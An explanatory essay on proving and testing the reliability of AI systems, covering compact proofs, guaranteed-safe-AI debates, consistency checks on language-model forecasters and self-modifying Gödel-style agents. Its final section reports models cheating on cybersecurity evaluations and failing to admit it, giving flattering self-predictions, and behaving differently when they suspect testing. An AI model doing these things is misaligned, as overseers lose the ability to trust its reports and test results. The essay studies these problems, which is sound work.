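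The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which gives the exact figure. If each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A shorter proof could check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, then how reliably the network copies each of the 64 numbers. Combining the worst results gives a lower bound on the accuracy. Shorter proofs generally give looser bounds. In this case, the worst case for attention and the worst case for copying may never occur in the same input, so the bound can be well below the true accuracy.

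If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but the bound is poor. Gross and colleagues therefore use the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. It cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method.

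Zhang and colleagues also used guarantees to test an explanation. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (components that select which words to draw on) in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. On 60 test sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that a tiny change to the input would not alter which word each head attended to most. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. These first-layer results do not depend on the sampled error estimate.

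Compact proofs are difficult mainly because trained networks follow a simple algorithm only approximately. The deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each one. If 1,000 deviations can each shift an output by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10. Gross and colleagues call these deviations structureless errors and found that they compound from one step to the next. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases.

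### Heuristic arguments

If those 1,000 deviations were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their total would typically be about 0.3 instead of 10. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method that could replace proof where proof is infeasible.

A heuristic argument first treats quantities as independent, then corrects the estimate when someone points out a connection between them. Mathematicians already reason this way about open problems. If the primes were scattered at random with their known density, a large even number would have very many chances to be the sum of two primes. This is a good reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture, but not a proof.

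For a neural network, the result would be an estimate of, say, how often it gives a harmful answer. The estimate would come from the parameters as well as from test runs, so it could in principle cover failures too rare to appear in tests. But unlike a valid proof, it can be overturned by a further argument. Deviations in a trained network may also have a common cause. An attacker who found an input that pushed all 1,000 deviations in the same direction would get the full shift of 10.

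### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system will have safe effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that such a system should have three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

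The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters for the specification and be conservative where possible.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for this approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. He argued that it should be illegal to build general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

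Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* in August 2024. Addition has an exact definition, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argued that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and measurements accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but did not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

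Steve Omohundro, who supports provable safety, replied to the post and accepted most of Dickson's specific points. He agreed that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious difficulties. But he expected the next decade to bring both much more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics.

He was right about the mathematics, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show. But better provers only make proofs easier to produce, and Dickson objects to the proofs' premises. If a proof starts from a wrong model of biology, it guarantees nothing about real organisms. The equation p(x) + p(n(x)) = 1 avoids this objection because it mentions only the network's outputs, but for the same reason, proving it doesn't show that those outputs are true.

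Gödel's completeness theorem does not guarantee that every safe system has a proof of its safety, although this supposed guarantee has been used as another argument for the programme. The theorem states that whatever holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A system can be safe in the real world and unsafe in some other model of the axioms, just as Con(PA) is true of the ordinary numbers but false in some models of PA. A safety proof therefore exists only if the axioms rule out every situation in which the system would be dangerous.

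Proving that a network will control a system safely is achievable when a few equations describe the network's surroundings well. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains nine control tasks, each combining a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety condition. The verifier has to prove that a system starting in a state defined as safe will stay in such states. Each task describes the system with two to six numbers. Nobody has a comparable model of the people and institutions that a general-purpose AI system would affect.

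## Testing for consistency and weighing what a system says about itself

When nobody can prove that a learned system's answers are consistent, people can test it by asking related questions and checking whether the answers contradict each other. They can also ask the system whether it is consistent. The tests are imperfect, but they give much better evidence than the system's assurances.

### Betting against a forecaster

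A consistency check can reveal an error before anyone knows the right answer. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one figure is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten such checks. They took 242 questions from two forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, and used GPT-4o to combine them into logically related sets. A language model then rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. The forecasting model answered each question separately.

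To measure how serious a violation is, they imagine a market whose prices start at the model's probabilities. A trader can move any price. If the event happens, moving its price from q to p pays ln(p/q) dollars, which is a loss if p is lower than q. If the event doesn't happen, the payment is ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The violation score, called the arbitrage metric, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the score is:

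−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains about 1 cent either way. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but there the trader is guaranteed a profit of almost 6 cents, because the same error matters more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 1 cent.

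The table shows five of the ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations are between violation scores and forecasting errors across all the models tested except those that forecast worse than chance. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from the websites and the second is for questions from news articles.

| Check | Requirement | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with forecasting error |
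|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 evaluation of language-model forecasters, is more favourable, reporting excellent scores for most models on two consistency measures. But both compare the possible outcomes of a single event, such as the candidates in one election, whereas Paleka and colleagues also combined different events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still describes incoherence between related forecasts as the norm, because users ask about each event separately and nothing makes the answers agree.

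### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Across all ten checks combined, violation scores correlated with forecasting errors at 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises this result as showing that consistency predicts accuracy, which is fair for the combined score but not for every check. On the news questions, models that did better on negation tended to forecast slightly worse. General ability also explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the same forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38, so the consistency score predicted those errors only somewhat better than an ordinary exam did.

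Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model several related questions, finds the prices to which the trader would move the market, and returns the new price for the original question. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

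Making forecasts consistent can make some of them less accurate. Suppose the right probabilities for an event and its negation are 0.7 and 0.3, and a model gives 0.7 and 0.5. Adjusting these to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them consistent and improves the second, but worsens the first, which may be the one the user asked for. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes this as stealing strength from one forecast instead of sharing it, and proposes using the evidence behind each forecast to decide which one to adjust.

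### Negation and rewording in newer models

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested models from three companies in April 2026. They wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One question asks whether cats are mammals, and a reformulation asks whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals.

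GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3%. It therefore contradicted itself on at least 38.6% of the questions, the difference between the two figures, by answering the original correctly and a reformulation incorrectly. The second figure does not directly give a contradiction rate, because a model that made the same mistake in all five versions would fail without contradicting itself. The reasoning model o4-mini answered all five versions correctly for 96.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for between 86% and 90%.

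Simple rewording caused little trouble. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and a passive-voice version correctly 98.7% of the time. With the contrapositive, which replaces "if A, then B" with "if not B, then not A", this fell to 72.4%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%, but did not improve the larger GPT-5.4 overall. GPT-5.4's score rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, which shows that a model can become less consistent by becoming more cautious.

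Accuracy can also depend on the form of a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy on sentences with the same meaning, depending on whether the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not". *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for the probabilities of a statement and its complement. On average, the gap between their sum and 1 was larger than the change in probability caused by rewording. But when the models were given relevant evidence, about three-quarters of the pairs from Qwen and Llama added up to exactly 1.

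Newer models may no longer make some of these errors. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models short logic programs and specified which of four formal definitions of negation to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every question right. This is good evidence that these models can apply an exact rule for negation when given one, but people rarely state such a rule in ordinary English.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

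Some inconsistencies appear only among three or more answers. If a model judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no two of these judgments conflict, but no ranking fits all three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) asked models to compare long answers to the same question and found such cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so all three models were more consistent than chance.

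Some cycles could be accidents, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this explanation. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If its answers came from a single ranking plus the usual kind of random noise, it would prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Every combination of model and dataset in the study broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain.

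*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly found that models' judgments about which moral violation is worse often fit no single ordering. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that cycles are more common in weaker models, and that earlier work found more cycles when the items are close in quality.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a better model answers 3,000 independent pairs of related questions without a contradiction. If it contradicts itself on a proportion p of such pairs, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 contradictions in a million pairs. A test of n pairs with no contradictions gives an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would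 take about three million pairs without a contradiction.

The pairs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 pairs consist of 100 questions with 30 rewordings each, and the model handles all the rewordings of a question the same way, the test is only as informative as 100 independent pairs, and the limit rises to about 3%. If developers use the test to find and fix mistakes, they need new questions to measure how many mistakes remain.

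The limit also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions. A system that shows no contradictions in a test on school arithmetic may still contradict itself when giving medical advice, or when someone is trying to provoke a contradiction. The limit covers only the relation that the test examined. A thousand assertions form about 500,000 pairs but 166 million groups of three, and a test on pairs does not check any of the larger groups.

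However many tests find no contradiction, the upper limit on the contradiction rate stays above zero. That is acceptable to a user who only needs contradictions to be rare, but not to someone who wants to use the model's assertions as axioms, since one contradiction would make the resulting theory useless.

### Replacing proof with testing in self-modifying systems

Designers of self-modifying systems have also moved from proof to testing. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function that measures success. The program rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that switching to a particular new version now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old one. Continuing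 with the old version includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would prove every rewrite beneficial. Consistent but false axioms about the environment could still lead the machine to accept a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber also holds that a proof for one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the new version will act on proofs from the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle may prevent the machine from finding that proof.

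The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, arguing that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes without a proof because tests show they work.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses tests to guide changes to its own code. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. An agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. It keeps every agent that still works and can edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to produce the next version.

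After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task. They also helped when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

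A higher score in this system does not guarantee a real improvement. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, more than 7 points above its result on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many agents by their scores on a small test can be expected to produce such a gap, because luck contributes to the winning score. The remaining gain is still large. Zhang and colleagues point out a more serious risk, that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated selection for high scores could make unsafe behaviour worse. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not change the language model or the rules for choosing parents.

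Later systems relax some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants.

### An error budget for self-modification

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, restore part of the lost guarantee. Their system accepts a change only if a statistical test on fresh data shows that the new version scores higher than the current one. A single test at the usual 5% level wrongly accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time, but a long series of such tests would eventually let some through. The system therefore divides one error budget among all the tests it will ever run. With a total budget of 5%, test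 number k may use:

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, the third about 0.42%, and so on. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, so the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, even if earlier results influence which changes it tries next.

In one experiment, the system trained an image classifier and tested two changes, each on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The system accepted the first change because the new version was right and the old one wrong on 3,941 draws, while the reverse was true on 954. The second change had looked slightly better during development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. On separate images, the accepted version was right 77.35% of the time, compared with 65.36% for the original.

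Wu and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which a program adjusted a method of numerical integration. When the program relied only on a quick preliminary test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did, although zero errors in 2,000 runs still allow a true rate of up to about 0.19%. Using the budget required almost nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment does not show that the shared budget was necessary.

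The shrinking budget also makes small improvements harder to accept. In one calculation, a test at the 5% level detected a small improvement 29% of the time, while the tenth test, at its stricter level, detected it less than 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is capped, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even over an unlimited run. This resembles Scrivens's result about classifiers that approve self-modifications.

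The guarantee covers only the average score on the chosen measure. A change can raise that average and still cause a rare disaster, and careful testing does not correct a badly chosen measure. The system must also never rewrite the testing program, the test data or the record of the budget. This restricts self-modification substantially, since Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite even its own proof searcher.

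### How much an assurance is worth

Suppose a user with no test results asks the system, "Are you consistent?" A "yes" is evidence of consistency only to the extent that an inconsistent system would be less likely to say it. If consistent systems say yes 99% of the time and inconsistent ones 95% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem a "yes" multiplies the odds of consistency by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A user who began at 50% should move to about 51%.

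A "no" would be far more informative. Consistent systems give it 1% of the time and inconsistent ones 5%, so the odds of consistency fall to a fifth and the probability drops from 50% to about 17%. Asking again adds little if the system always gives the same answer. If a formal theory meets the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem other than consistency, a proof within the theory of its own consistency would show that it is inconsistent.

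The figures 99% and 95% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But researchers have tested whether models describe their own behaviour accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as dropping a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. They used nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they tested with and without extra reasoning.

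When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour, which is close to none. Giving it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave it the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with the model's behaviour, at 0.35. The models' answers seemed to describe AI assistants in general rather than the individual models.

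Asking models about themselves reliably made their answers more flattering. Their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models did not predict detectably better than the smaller ones, although a small advantage is still possible. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

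None of the nine evaluations measured logical consistency, so their results apply to the question "Are you consistent?" only by analogy. But if a model answers that question from a general idea of what AI assistants are like, consistent and inconsistent models will give much the same answer, and hearing it will hardly change the odds that the model is consistent.

Other experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained to predict those same responses. Critics replied that a model predicts any similar model well and is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that trained models to give randomly chosen weights to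 different factors in a decision. The models later reported those weights accurately, which they could not have done from general knowledge of AI assistants.

Singh and colleagues are more sceptical about an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey altered the numbers inside Claude models while they were running, and the models could sometimes detect the change. Singh's team ran a similar experiment on four open-weight models and added cases in which only an unusual prompt pushed the model towards an idea. The models often reported internal tampering in these cases too, even when the instructions explained the difference, so they may have detected only that something was odd. The team could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models, so this doesn't settle what those models can detect.

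Models' reports of what they have just done are also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught five leading models cheating on cybersecurity tests. When asked, the models named the wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

A model's assurance that it is consistent would be worth more if someone had measured the contradiction rates of many models, asked each one about its consistency, and found that the answers differed. Even then, testing the model directly would be more informative. If direct testing is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, which is about as informative as asking the model about itself and less biased. Any of these tests provides weaker evidence if a model suspects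 that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This concern adds to the loss of oversight described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
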